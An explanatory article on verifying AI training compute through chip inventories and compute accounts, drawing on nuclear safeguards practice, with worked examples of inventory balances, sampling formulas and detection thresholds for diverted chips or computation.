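# Verifying AI training compute and chip accounts through periodic reporting and inspection

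## What are chip and compute accounts, and what would an inspector check?

Chip accounts and compute accounts are records that a government, an auditor or a treaty body could require from anyone who owns a large number of AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors used to train and run large AI models. A chip account lists the chips an owner holds and where they are. A compute account records how much computation those chips did over a given period and which jobs used it. Together they offer an indirect check on AI development, because if an inspector can trace nearly all of the chips and computation to permitted work, little is left for a forbidden project. For AI this is still mostly a proposal, modelled on the accounting that international inspectors have applied to uranium and plutonium for half a century.

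### Why large training runs are countable

Computation is measured here in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10²³. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so training GPT-3 would take about ten years on one H100 or one year on ten. Training a projected model of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take about 4,030 H100s.

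Those numbers assume that every chip runs at its maximum rate, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other. The share of its maximum rate that a chip achieves is its utilisation, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives about 50% as a common figure for training. At 50%, a developer needs about 8,060 chips rather than 4,030, or about 32,000 to train the model in three months rather than twelve.

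Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for data-centre chips. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it across many chips, which exchange results throughout training. This requires very fast links between chips, which data-centre processors have and gaming cards mostly lack. Suitable chips are also hard to obtain. As of 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide able to make chips at the required level of miniaturisation, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* attributes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan.

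Baker and colleagues compare chips with other things AI developers need that could be accounted for instead, asking how specialised each one is and how much physical space it takes up. Electricity is bulky but everyone uses it, while datasets and algorithms take up almost no room. Chips are both fairly specialised and fairly large, so an inspector can track them without prying into much unrelated activity.

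This approach depends on the most worrying models continuing to need very large training runs, which Shavit treats as an open question. It also does not cover small projects. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to "large-scale" use, meaning the computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months.

### A stock and a flow

A chip account records a stock of chips, which inspectors can count. Suppose a data centre starts the quarter with 10,000 chips, receives 1,200, sends 300 to another site and scraps 100 (the numbers are invented). Its book inventory, the number of chips it should have according to its records, is 10,800. Inspectors then count the physical inventory, the chips that are actually there, and find 10,740, so 60 are missing. The cause may be a clerical error or diversion, which means moving declared chips, or using declared computing capacity, for a purpose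 or in a place that the rules do not allow. In either case, the discrepancy is an exact number of chips, so the inspector can ask for the 60 missing serial numbers.

A compute account records a flow, and the flow is gone by the time anyone comes to check it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a proposal for checking how buyers use exported chips, gives the usual formula:

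compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

For example, if an owner runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 30 days at an estimated utilisation of 40%, the chips should do about 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the owner's declared jobs add up to 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the remaining 2.1 × 10²³ or so is unaccounted-for compute. That is about two thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3.

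But the 40% utilisation was an estimate. If the chips ran at 32%, they did only 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP and the gap disappears. In that case, the owner was honest and had somewhat inefficient software. Inspectors would face this difficulty in practice too. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, and there is no simple way to determine it from outside.

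So an inspector has to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm, and that choice affects two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance that a given violation triggers an alarm or comes to light in some other way. The false-alarm probability is the chance that a compliant owner triggers one. An inspector who raised an alarm at every gap above 10% would have accused the honest owner in the example. One who raised an alarm only at gaps above 30% would not have, but would also miss a real diversion of a fifth of the cluster.

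The two accounts also suit different rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) matches compute over a period to limits on training run size, and the computing power available at a given moment to caps on what a cloud company may supply to a customer. Neither account can replace the other, because finding every chip in its rack does not show an inspector what the chips did last month, and even a perfect record of one cluster's work does not cover chips in a warehouse elsewhere.

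### The reporting and inspection cycle

The operator is the company or state that holds the chips and submits the reports. The inspector is whoever checks those reports, such as a regulator, an auditor, a treaty body or another state. Much of the literature calls them the "Prover" and the "Verifier", terms from computer security. Reporting and inspection repeat at fixed intervals. The accounting period is the time between one closing of the account and the next, and could be a few days or a few months.

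Each round begins with a declaration. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, operators declare which large clusters they own and what they used them for. The account of use includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, training and usage data, and information about utilisation. No company would hand this material to a rival government unprotected, so they propose checking it on computers that both sides have secured and that release little more than a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant".

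The inspector then compares the declaration with other records. At a cloud company, the inspector can add up the chip-hours used by each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours billed. Declared chip holdings can be compared with sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have authorities collect several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors and look for chips that are not in any declared cluster.

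Records can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, so inspectors also need to visit. Shavit describes how they would check a single chip. The inspector picks a serial number at random from the operator's list, and the operator produces the chip, either on site or at a neutral location. The inspector confirms the number, reads the log of the chip's activity, and looks for signs of tampering with the logging. This tests whether declared chips are present and operating as they should, but it does not find undeclared ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds a search for those, in which inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, check some of their identifiers against the list, and look into rooms that supposedly contain no chips. Visits at random times and short notice give operators less opportunity to hide violations. *Hardware-Level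 Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now and says it has the strongest precedent, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot give continuous coverage.

Most discrepancies will be ambiguous, like the sixty chips or the missing fifth of the compute. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector first ask for clarification and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, conduct a focused investigation of the site, with more samples and interviews. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, sometimes has an entire inventory taken again, at considerable cost. The next steps are more intrusive tests than the rules normally allow and, in extreme cases, a demand that the operator switch clusters off during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous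 violations, since an operator could otherwise commit many of them that together amount to a serious one.

Enforcement is separate from inspection and is often done by a different body. The IAEA, for example, refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and does not punish anyone itself. An operator's refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

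### Two kinds of operator

How much of this an inspector can believe depends heavily on who the operator is. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary" throughout, an operator that would like to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A company and a state can both fit that description, but they have very different means.

In the domestic setting, a government checks companies on its own territory, so it can require them to keep records and fine or prosecute them for false ones. It can also use the cloud companies that rent out chips as a second source. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer gives notice of a large training run and the cloud company confirms the notice before granting access to the chips. To lie, the developer would then need the cloud company to lie too.

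Export regulation is a variant in which the chips are outside the regulator's country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, as the regulator and proposes compute audits as a check if the agency limits how much compute cloud companies may supply to certain customers. The regulator still has leverage over anyone who wants to buy more chips, but it has much less control over who may enter a building in another country.

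Under an international agreement, the operator may be a state or a state-backed company, so one government may control all the supposedly independent records. A government could order several firms to contribute a small share of their chips to one secret run, so that no single firm's account looks unusual. It could pressure a domestic chip designer to misstate a chip's speed or plant a flaw in the logging software. It could also intimidate potential whistleblowers. Rival states have accepted inspections when the other side accepted them too. Under the START treaties, for example, Russia let American inspectors conduct random checks of its missiles. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks compute verification between rivals would first need more secure hardware and joint scrutiny of that hardware for hidden backdoors.

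### From uranium to chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to report how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Plant operators keep the records, states report the totals, and IAEA inspectors check them by counting and weighing the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. Accounting for all the uranium and plutonium shows that none of it has gone into a bomb.

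Two 2023 papers applied this to AI. Shavit proposed that chips save snapshots of the model in their memory at random moments, that operators keep a transcript of each training run to explain the snapshots, and that governments maintain a directory of who owns which chip. Shavit also gave a formula for the number of chips to sample. Baker reviewed the nuclear record and sketched "AI chip accounts", in which states would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip, as well as the machines that make the chips. Baker presented this as a demonstration that familiar methods could work, not as a policy recommendation.

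The analogy with nuclear inspection fits chips better than compute. Uranium and AI chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, both are kept in facilities that hold many secrets, and the chip supply chain is, if anything, more concentrated than the nuclear one. But uranium enrichment releases particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI training. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to establish what a piece of software did.

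In 2025 Baker and colleagues divided the inspector's task more finely. They started from the IAEA's distinction between checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete, and arrived at four subgoals:

- 1.A: the declared work really took place as described.
- 1.B: the declared work, taken as described, complies with the rules.
- 2.A: known clusters did no large undeclared work.
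- 2.B: there are no large hidden clusters.

If all four hold, the operator has not broken the rules through large-scale use of AI chips. A compute account helps establish 2.A, but only if 1.A also holds, because otherwise the operator could fill any gap in the account with invented jobs. A chip account helps establish 2.B, but only as far as records of known chips can. Not every rule requires all four. For example, an inspector needs only 2.B to verify a cap on how much computing power a state owns, because it doesn't matter what the chips are doing.

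The division is useful mainly for finding the weak point of a scheme. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations and 95% of undeclared jobs on known clusters, but only 40% of hidden clusters. An operator choosing the route least likely to be detected would build a hidden cluster, so the whole scheme's detection probability is about 40%. However, Baker and colleagues note that the operator may find that route too expensive. It may also combine violations that are each too small to notice, such as some undeclared work on known chips and some on hidden ones. To catch such combinations, they suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at perhaps half the overall threshold.

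Known clusters deserve attention even though they are already monitored, because they hold most of the chips. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues, violators would prefer to use monitored clusters if they could avoid detection. Technical work has since adopted the four-part division. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that pass in and out of a cluster as evidence for 1.A and 1.B, but does not address 2.B. There is less agreement on methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors may demand access to a suspicious site, but only three include rerunning declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

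## How can an inspector tell that chips are missing?

An inspector finds missing chips by comparing the book inventory with the physical inventory. The physical count is tedious but simple. The book inventory is harder to get right because it depends on several companies' records of every delivery, repair, transfer and disposal since the last count.

### The inventory identity

Nuclear inspectors use a single equation for this, which the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) gives for uranium and plutonium. Rewritten for chips, it is:

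book inventory = opening stock + receipts − transfers out − retirements

Each new account starts from the physical count made at the end of the previous period, not from the operator's old books. At the end of the new period, the inspector counts again and subtracts the result from the book inventory. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is negative if the inspector counts more than the books show. A positive difference gives an estimate of how much could be missing, but it does not prove diversion.

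Plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid almost never find zero difference between the recorded and measured amounts, because every measurement has some error. Where the material comes in separate countable items, the IAEA normally expects exactly zero. Chips are countable items, so an inspector could hold a data centre to the same standard. This assumes that each chip has a unique, permanent identifier and that everyone agrees on what counts as one unit. Agreeing on the unit takes some care, because operators buy chips in servers of eight or racks of 72, and an account that lists servers in one line and chips in another will not balance.

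This example covers one accounting period at one site, and all its numbers are invented except the chip failure rate. That rate comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre that physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would have about 23 failures in a quarter.

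| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Counted on 31 December | 20,000 |
| New chips that arrived | + 2,000 |
| Replacements from the manufacturer | + 10 |
| Sent to another site | − 500 |
| Failed chips sent back to the manufacturer | − 15 |
| Old chips destroyed, with certificates | − 100 |
| **Book inventory on 31 March** | **21,395** |
| Counted on 31 March | 21,377 |
| **Missing** | **18** |

The supplier dispatched 2,400 new chips during the quarter, but 400 of them were still in transit on 31 March. An inspector who used the supplier's total would expect 21,795 chips and wrongly conclude that 418 were missing. The 400 belong in a separate account of chips in transit until the site signs for them.

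Failed chips cause a smaller error. Of the 23 that failed, 15 went back to the manufacturer and eight are on a shelf in the storeroom. Those eight are still part of the stock, so an inspector who counted only the chips in the racks would report 26 missing instead of 18. The inspector can at least see easily that a shelved chip is not in use, because AI chips need server racks, cooling and networking equipment to run (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

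The ten replacement chips have new serial numbers. If the operator doesn't update the list after the swaps, the total will still be right, but the list will include ten chips that have left the building. An inspector who asks to see one of them will think it is missing.

The inspector should compare lists of serial numbers, not just totals. A shortfall of 18 might mean that 18 chips are gone, or that 30 are gone and 12 unlisted chips have replaced some of them. If an operator swapped 18 new chips for 18 old ones, the totals would still match.

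The inspector also has to decide how large an area each account covers. The IAEA divides facilities into "material balance areas" and requires reports of material that moves between areas, but not of material that moves within one. If the operator's whole company were one area, the operator would not have to report the transfer of 500 chips, which would reduce paperwork. But the inspector would know only that the company was missing 18 chips, not which building to search.

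### What the reports contain

A useful report lists each chip's serial number, model, location and owner, and the dates on which any of these changed. The location should be precise enough for an inspector to walk to the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that companies submit a rack map before a visit, along with shipping and receiving logs. The report should list the owner separately because the company that owns a chip may not run the building that houses it.

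*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central, tamper-resistant database in which the manufacturer would register each chip. The database would then record the chip's successive owners, its declared use and every transfer between organisations or across borders. It would need a lot of entries, because manufacturers make millions of these chips a year and the chips are easy to carry. The paper also warns that without routine checks such a register could become merely symbolic.

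Mismatched dates can hide missing chips. If a lorry delivers 200 chips on the day of the count, and the inspector counts them but the clerk doesn't enter them until the next morning, the site appears to have 200 chips too many. This surplus could hide a loss of the same size. The IAEA deals with this by treating every change on the day of a count as having happened before the count. States must report changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and the result of a count within 30 days of the count. If they find a mistake, they correct it in a later report, and the agency keeps a record of all the changes. All of these rules would work for chips with little change.

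### Matching a shipment with a receipt

An operator's own records are weak evidence that it received only the chips it reports. The supplier's records are better evidence because a different company keeps them.

In a matching system, the supplier would file the serial numbers in each shipment, with the date, the carrier and the customer. The buyer would scan the chips on arrival and file its own list. If a serial number is on both lists, the chip moves from the transit account into the buyer's book inventory. If the number is only on the supplier's list, the chip counts as in transit until the delivery is overdue, and then someone has to look for it. If the number is only on the buyer's list, either the supplier made a mistake or the chip came from somewhere else.

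The IAEA's rules cover cases where a shipper's and a receiver's figures disagree. The receiving plant first enters the quantity the shipper stated, then reports any difference from its own measurement as a separate entry called a shipper/receiver difference. Under the same rule, a chip buyer that received 1,990 chips from a supplier that stated 2,000 would record 2,000 received and a difference of ten. If the buyer recorded only the 1,990, both companies' books would balance and neither would show that ten chips were missing.

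Missing chips are harder to detect when chips pass through several hands. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Dell, or from one of many small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that following every chip through this network is not feasible. It proposes taking a random sample of exported chips and tracing each one through its export licence, invoice, carrier tracking data, bill of lading (which lists a shipment's contents and the parties to it) and warehouse receiving report. It rates the effectiveness of document checks as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. It considers the checks mainly useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited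 customers.

Holding resellers liable for missing chips could make them more careful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that records who is responsible for each advanced chip. If a chip disappears, the last holder in the chain is to blame. A distributor would then want a signed receipt for everything it passed on. Under current US export law, by contrast, unless Nvidia and the server builders had reason to know that a reseller planned to divert chips, they are not liable for what the reseller's customers do with them.

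Transit is a weak point because some of the technical checks do not work on a chip in a box. For example, an inspector can estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal, but only if the chip has power and a network connection. If chips vanish between the warehouse and the data centre, the transit account may therefore be the only record that reveals the loss. Baker suggests video surveillance of chips in transit and inspections of storage facilities, including soon after production.

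### Who keeps the register

Inspectors need a list of the operator's chips that the operator cannot change on its own. Shavit proposes a "chip-owner directory", which would track chips from the factory onward. Monitors at the few plants that can make advanced chips would establish how many are produced worldwide. They would then follow the silicon wafers to the firms that cut and package them, and at each step the most recent holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. When a finished chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's identifier to that owner. Owners would report any resale or damage. If an owner claimed to have lost a large number of chips, or to have destroyed them beyond recognition, the directory's keepers could investigate whether this was a cover story.

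Shavit thinks an international consortium might have to run the directory, since both inspectors and the people they inspect have to accept it. The burden on owners looks manageable because data-centre companies buy most of these chips and are used to tracking expensive equipment. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy a few chips, as long as their share stays small.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025, relies more on controlling where chips are. To stop the development of AI that far surpasses humans, it would gather nearly all AI chips into declared buildings that inspectors can watch. The rule applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips belong to the same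 set if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and their serial numbers "where available". States would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move. This is stricter than the nuclear rules on inventory changes described above, under which a state reports a movement after it happens. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster.

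The draft also sets strict rules for broken chips. A chip that no longer works still counts as a working chip in the accounts until the technical body has certified its destruction, and the owner may not sell its parts without permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar proposal for export controls and compares it to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials. These rules close a loophole. In the example above, the site wrote off 100 old chips. If no one had to certify their destruction, the operator could write off 100 working chips instead, sell them, and still present an account that balanced.

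The MIRI draft would let owners keep their chips, and large data centres could mostly stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger building, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would have to avoid scattering chips over so many sites that nobody could monitor them all. Having fewer sites would make the accounts easier to check, because each additional site means more transfers to record and another place to visit.

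Shavit's directory would list nearly every new data-centre chip, but it would rely on owners to report what happened to each one afterwards. The MIRI draft would put inspectors at the sites but does not register chips outside covered clusters. For those chips, it calls only for states to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone is collecting them.

### The first inventory

All of this depends on a correct first inventory. There is no earlier count to compare it with, and later accounts won't reveal a mistake in it. Suppose an operator has 25,000 chips, declares 20,000, and reports honestly on those 20,000 from then on. Every account will balance and every listed chip will be in its rack, even though 5,000 chips were never declared.

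So an inspector has to check the opening declaration against something else, most obviously past sales. If records show that a company bought 25,000 chips and it declares 20,000, it has to explain where the other 5,000 went. But sales records become less useful as they age. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that licence applications and export filings show the total shipped to a customer over the years, not what the customer has now. Some of the chips will have since failed or gone to a second owner who kept no records.

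Some missing chips may never be recovered. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold and that governments might not be able to locate many of them. The problem has grown since then. The MIRI draft estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Sales records may well list those chips under buyers who no longer have them.

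Under MIRI's proposal, authorities would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could break the rules fastest. On the first day, they would identify clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and send staff to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips. They would reach clusters of more than 1,000 by day 10, those of about 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters only in the second year. This last date seems to conflict with the treaty text, which requires a complete register within 120 days. But the delay would affect relatively few chips, because most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities.

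The paper acknowledges that going in stages gives states more time to hide chips. Some of its other measures are compulsory or covert, such as mandatory reporting and sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips. Others would encourage owners to come forward with their chips. Governments could offer to buy them, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them into monitored buildings. They could also buy broken chips cheaply, so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere.

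Even without a reliable list of a company's chips, an inspector can sometimes tell from a visit that some are missing. If the company is known to have bought a very large number of chips and its data centre is far too small to hold them, the inspector hardly needs the exact serial numbers.

### How many chips to check

Once there is a list, the inspector has to compare it with the chips. Shavit assumes that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, including a look at each chip's activity log and a search for signs of tampering. Checking all 100,000 chips of a large operator would therefore take up to 100 inspectors working for a year. But to learn that chips are missing, the inspector needs to find only one listed chip that is not there, and basic probability gives the number of checks this takes.

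Let N be the number of chips on the list and d the number that are missing. The inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. For any one missing chip, the chance that the sample leaves it out is 1 − n/N. The chance that the sample leaves out all d of them is approximately

(1 − n/N)^d

Let b be the risk of missing the diversion that the inspector is willing to accept. Setting the expression equal to b and solving for n gives

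n ≈ N × (1 − b^(1/d))

This is an approximation because the inspector never draws the same chip twice. If one missing chip is not in the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it. The exact formula requires one or two fewer checks in the cases below, so the approximation is slightly conservative.

For a list of 100,000 chips and an accepted risk of 5%, the results are:

| Chips missing | Share of the stock | Checks needed |
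|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 25,900 |

By Shavit's figure, one inspector would need about four months to make 300 checks. Finding a loss of 100 chips would take three inspectors a year, and finding a loss of ten would take 26 inspectors a year. Inspectors would have to check 95,000 chips to find a single missing one with the same confidence.

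If the sample is a small part of the stock, an inspector who accepts a 5% risk of finding none of the missing chips needs to check roughly three divided by the share missing. If 1% of the chips are missing, about 300 checks are enough, whether the operator has 100,000 chips or a million. But an inspector usually cares about a fixed number of missing chips, because that number determines how large a model someone could train with them. A loss of 1,000 chips is 1% of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.1% of a million, so the inspector would need about 3,000 checks at the larger operator.

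The size of loss worth looking for depends on how long the missing chips would take to complete a banned training run. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. According to its appendix, a thousand H100s would reach that limit in about 12 days, a hundred in about four months, and sixteen in two years. By the same arithmetic, ten would need more than three years. An inspector enforcing the limit would therefore have good reason to make 2,950 checks to look for a hundred missing chips, but much less reason to make 25,900 to look for ten. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly argues, without the calculation, that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion for a large training run because such a run needs so many chips.

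Shavit's sampling formula, mentioned earlier, gives the number of chips to inspect to catch one that took part in a forbidden training run, not to find out whether chips are missing. A chip used in such a run may be where it should be, so the evidence is a snapshot in its log, which it may not have saved. At Shavit's suggested rate of one snapshot every ten days, about 5% of the chips in a month-long run would save none. Inspectors looking for missing chips don't face this uncertainty, because a chip's absence is itself the evidence they need.

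### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds only if the inspector picks the serial numbers at random after the operator has committed to the list. If the operator can edit the list after learning which chips the inspector wants to see, it can add a false record that any missing chip was transferred last week. If it knows the selection well in advance, it can borrow those chips back for the inspection.

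The inspector also has to confirm that the chip is the right one. A replica with a copied label would pass a careless inspection, and US prosecutors allege in a 2026 indictment that smugglers used dummy servers in this way. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests reading serial numbers as a first screen and then verifying the chip's identity with its cryptographic key, which requires switching the chip on.

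Chips must not move between buildings during an inspection. Otherwise, the operator could show the inspector a chip in one building and then drive it to the next to be counted again. The simplest remedies are to suspend transfers until the checks are finished or to visit several sites at the same time.

An inspector may be able to check for missing chips without travelling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes "random return requests", in which the regulator picks serial numbers from a central registry and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If a chip arrives in time, it was probably in the country when the request went out. This does not show that it was in its declared rack, but for export controls the country matters most. Data centres already swap out failed chips, so a few extra removals would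 not disrupt them much, and the regulator could lend replacements. The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise fake chips.

Inspectors could also check every chip remotely instead of taking a sample. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The same paper cites an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of such servers, and Nvidia is developing a version. This would be a cheap way to notice that a thousand chips had stopped replying. But chips on a shelf or in a crate don't reply either, and operators may find ways to manipulate the delay, so inspectors would still have to check in person.

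Even when all the assumptions hold, chips may still be missing after an inspector checks 300 and finds them all. The check would probably have detected a loss of 1,000 or more, but it would have had a 74% chance of missing a loss of 100.

A chip can appear to be missing because of a clerical error, so finding one missing does not prove diversion. Suppose an honest operator has errors in 0.1% of its records, so that 100 of its 100,000 chips are not where the list puts them. An inspector who samples 2,950 chips will find about three of these errors on average, and at least one in 95% of inspections. If 100 chips had been stolen instead, the sample would give the same results. Inspectors should therefore ask about a missing chip before concluding that it was diverted, and this kind of sampling works well only if operators keep very accurate records.

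### Losses spread over many sites

An operator with many sites can try to exploit how the inspector divides up the work. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, and the inspector wants to detect the loss of 100 chips. The inspector might naturally set this as the target for each site. According to the formula, checking 30 of a site's 1,000 chips is enough to notice, with 95% probability, that 100 of them are missing.

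If an operator takes one chip from each of 100 sites that hold 1,000 chips each, 30 checks at any one site have only a 3% chance of finding the gap. Even if a local inspector finds it, one missing chip in a thousand looks like a clerical error and is well below the normal annual failure rate, so the inspector might reasonably close the case. Every site can therefore pass its inspection even though 100 chips are missing in total.

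Taking chips from several sites instead of one does not help the operator avoid detection if the inspector draws 2,950 serial numbers at random from the sites' combined list. Each missing chip has about a 3% chance of being in the sample wherever it came from, so the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 missing chips.

The inspector could get nearly the same result with 30 checks at each of the 100 sites, if someone adds up the findings. The problem comes from judging each site by itself, or from visiting only one and assuming that the 95% applies to the whole company.

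Drawing the sample from the whole stock also makes travel expensive, because the sample will include chips at practically every site. Choosing ten sites at random and checking about 295 chips at each would save on travel, and would have a 97% chance of detecting a loss of one chip per site. But if all 100 missing chips came from a single site, the inspector would have only a 10% chance of going there, so an operator who knew the inspector's habits would take them all from one site.

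The same reasoning applies when a government spreads a secret project over several companies. Shavit proposes treating all the operators as one and sampling from the world's entire stock of chips, which takes far more checks. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that catching every forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP with 90% probability would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. This would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Catching smaller runs would take more inspectors because those runs use fewer chips, so Shavit expects worldwide sampling to be practical only for the largest runs.

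## Can training compute be accounted for as chips can?

Training compute can be accounted for only roughly. An inspector can count chips exactly but has to estimate how much computation they did, and any error in the estimate looks the same as missing computation. At a large data centre, an error of a few per cent amounts to enough computation to train a large model.

### The compute balance

The compute balance puts the earlier calculation of unaccounted-for compute into one line:

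unaccounted-for compute = (chips × peak rate × utilisation × time) − declared work

An inspector can usually calculate a declared job's FLOP from the model's size and the amount of data it processed. Baker and colleagues also suggest rerunning part of the job with profiling software or reading performance counters built into the hardware.

A compute balance resembles a chip inventory, except that it has no opening or closing stock, because unused computing capacity does not carry over from one day to the next. If the figures look wrong, inspectors can recount the chips, but they can only recalculate the compute from whatever records exist.

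An operator's claim that its chips were idle also needs evidence, because the chips could have been training a model during those hours.

### Material unaccounted for

A compute balance will almost never come to exactly zero. In this respect compute is more like plutonium powder than like chips, because some "material unaccounted for" is normal with the powder even when the plant's operator is honest.

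Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium between two inventories, and the standard error of the balance (the typical size of its measurement error) is 10 kg. These numbers are invented. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of results fall within 10 kg of the truth. Even if nobody takes anything, about one account in six will show a loss of more than 10 kg. If someone takes 5 kg, it will be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

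Choosing the alarm threshold therefore means trading off missed thefts against false alarms, as in a compute account, and only better measurements can reduce both.

To apply this to AI chips, an inspector has to assume that errors in the compute estimate, like measurement errors, are as likely to be too high as too low and have a known typical size. A nuclear laboratory can test its scales with a known weight, but the main error in a compute balance comes from utilisation, which depends on how well the operator's own engineers write their software. The assumption is therefore much less safe for compute.

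### How large a diversion would show up

An operator running 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 30 days performs about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the inspector's estimate of this total has a standard error of 3%, or 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that the errors are normally distributed, and that the inspector knows the declared work exactly. The 3% figure is an optimistic assumption chosen for illustration.

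The inspector accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest operator. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the mean, so the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 3.1 × 10²⁴, or about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the operator diverts some computation, the likely results all move up by that amount. A diversion exactly as large as the threshold would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of it as to add to it. For a 95% detection probability, the diversion has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

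smallest reliably detected diversion = (1.645 + 1.645) × 3.1 × 10²⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about a tenth of everything the data centre did, or the work of 9,900 chips for the whole month. It is more than 30 times the training compute of GPT-3 and ten times the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. A secret run exactly at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would trigger the alarm about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest operator, so the inspector would learn very little from the alarm.

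An inspector who wanted a false alarm rate of only 1% would have to raise the threshold to about 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chance of detecting the 10²⁵ FLOP diversion would then fall from 95% to about 83%.

Better measurement helps more than moving the threshold. For the same data centre, with 5% false alarms and 95% detection:

| Standard error of the total | Smallest reliably detected diversion (FLOP) | Equivalent number of chips for 30 days |
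|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 990 |
| 1% | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3,300 |
| 3% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 9,900 |
| 10% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 32,900 |

To catch a run at MIRI's limit reliably, the inspector would have to know the total with a standard error of about 0.3%.

The same percentage error leaves less compute unaccounted for at a smaller site. At a site with 10,000 chips and a 3% error, an inspector could reliably detect a diversion of 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute balance is therefore least sensitive to diversion at the largest operators, which are also most able to train a very large model.

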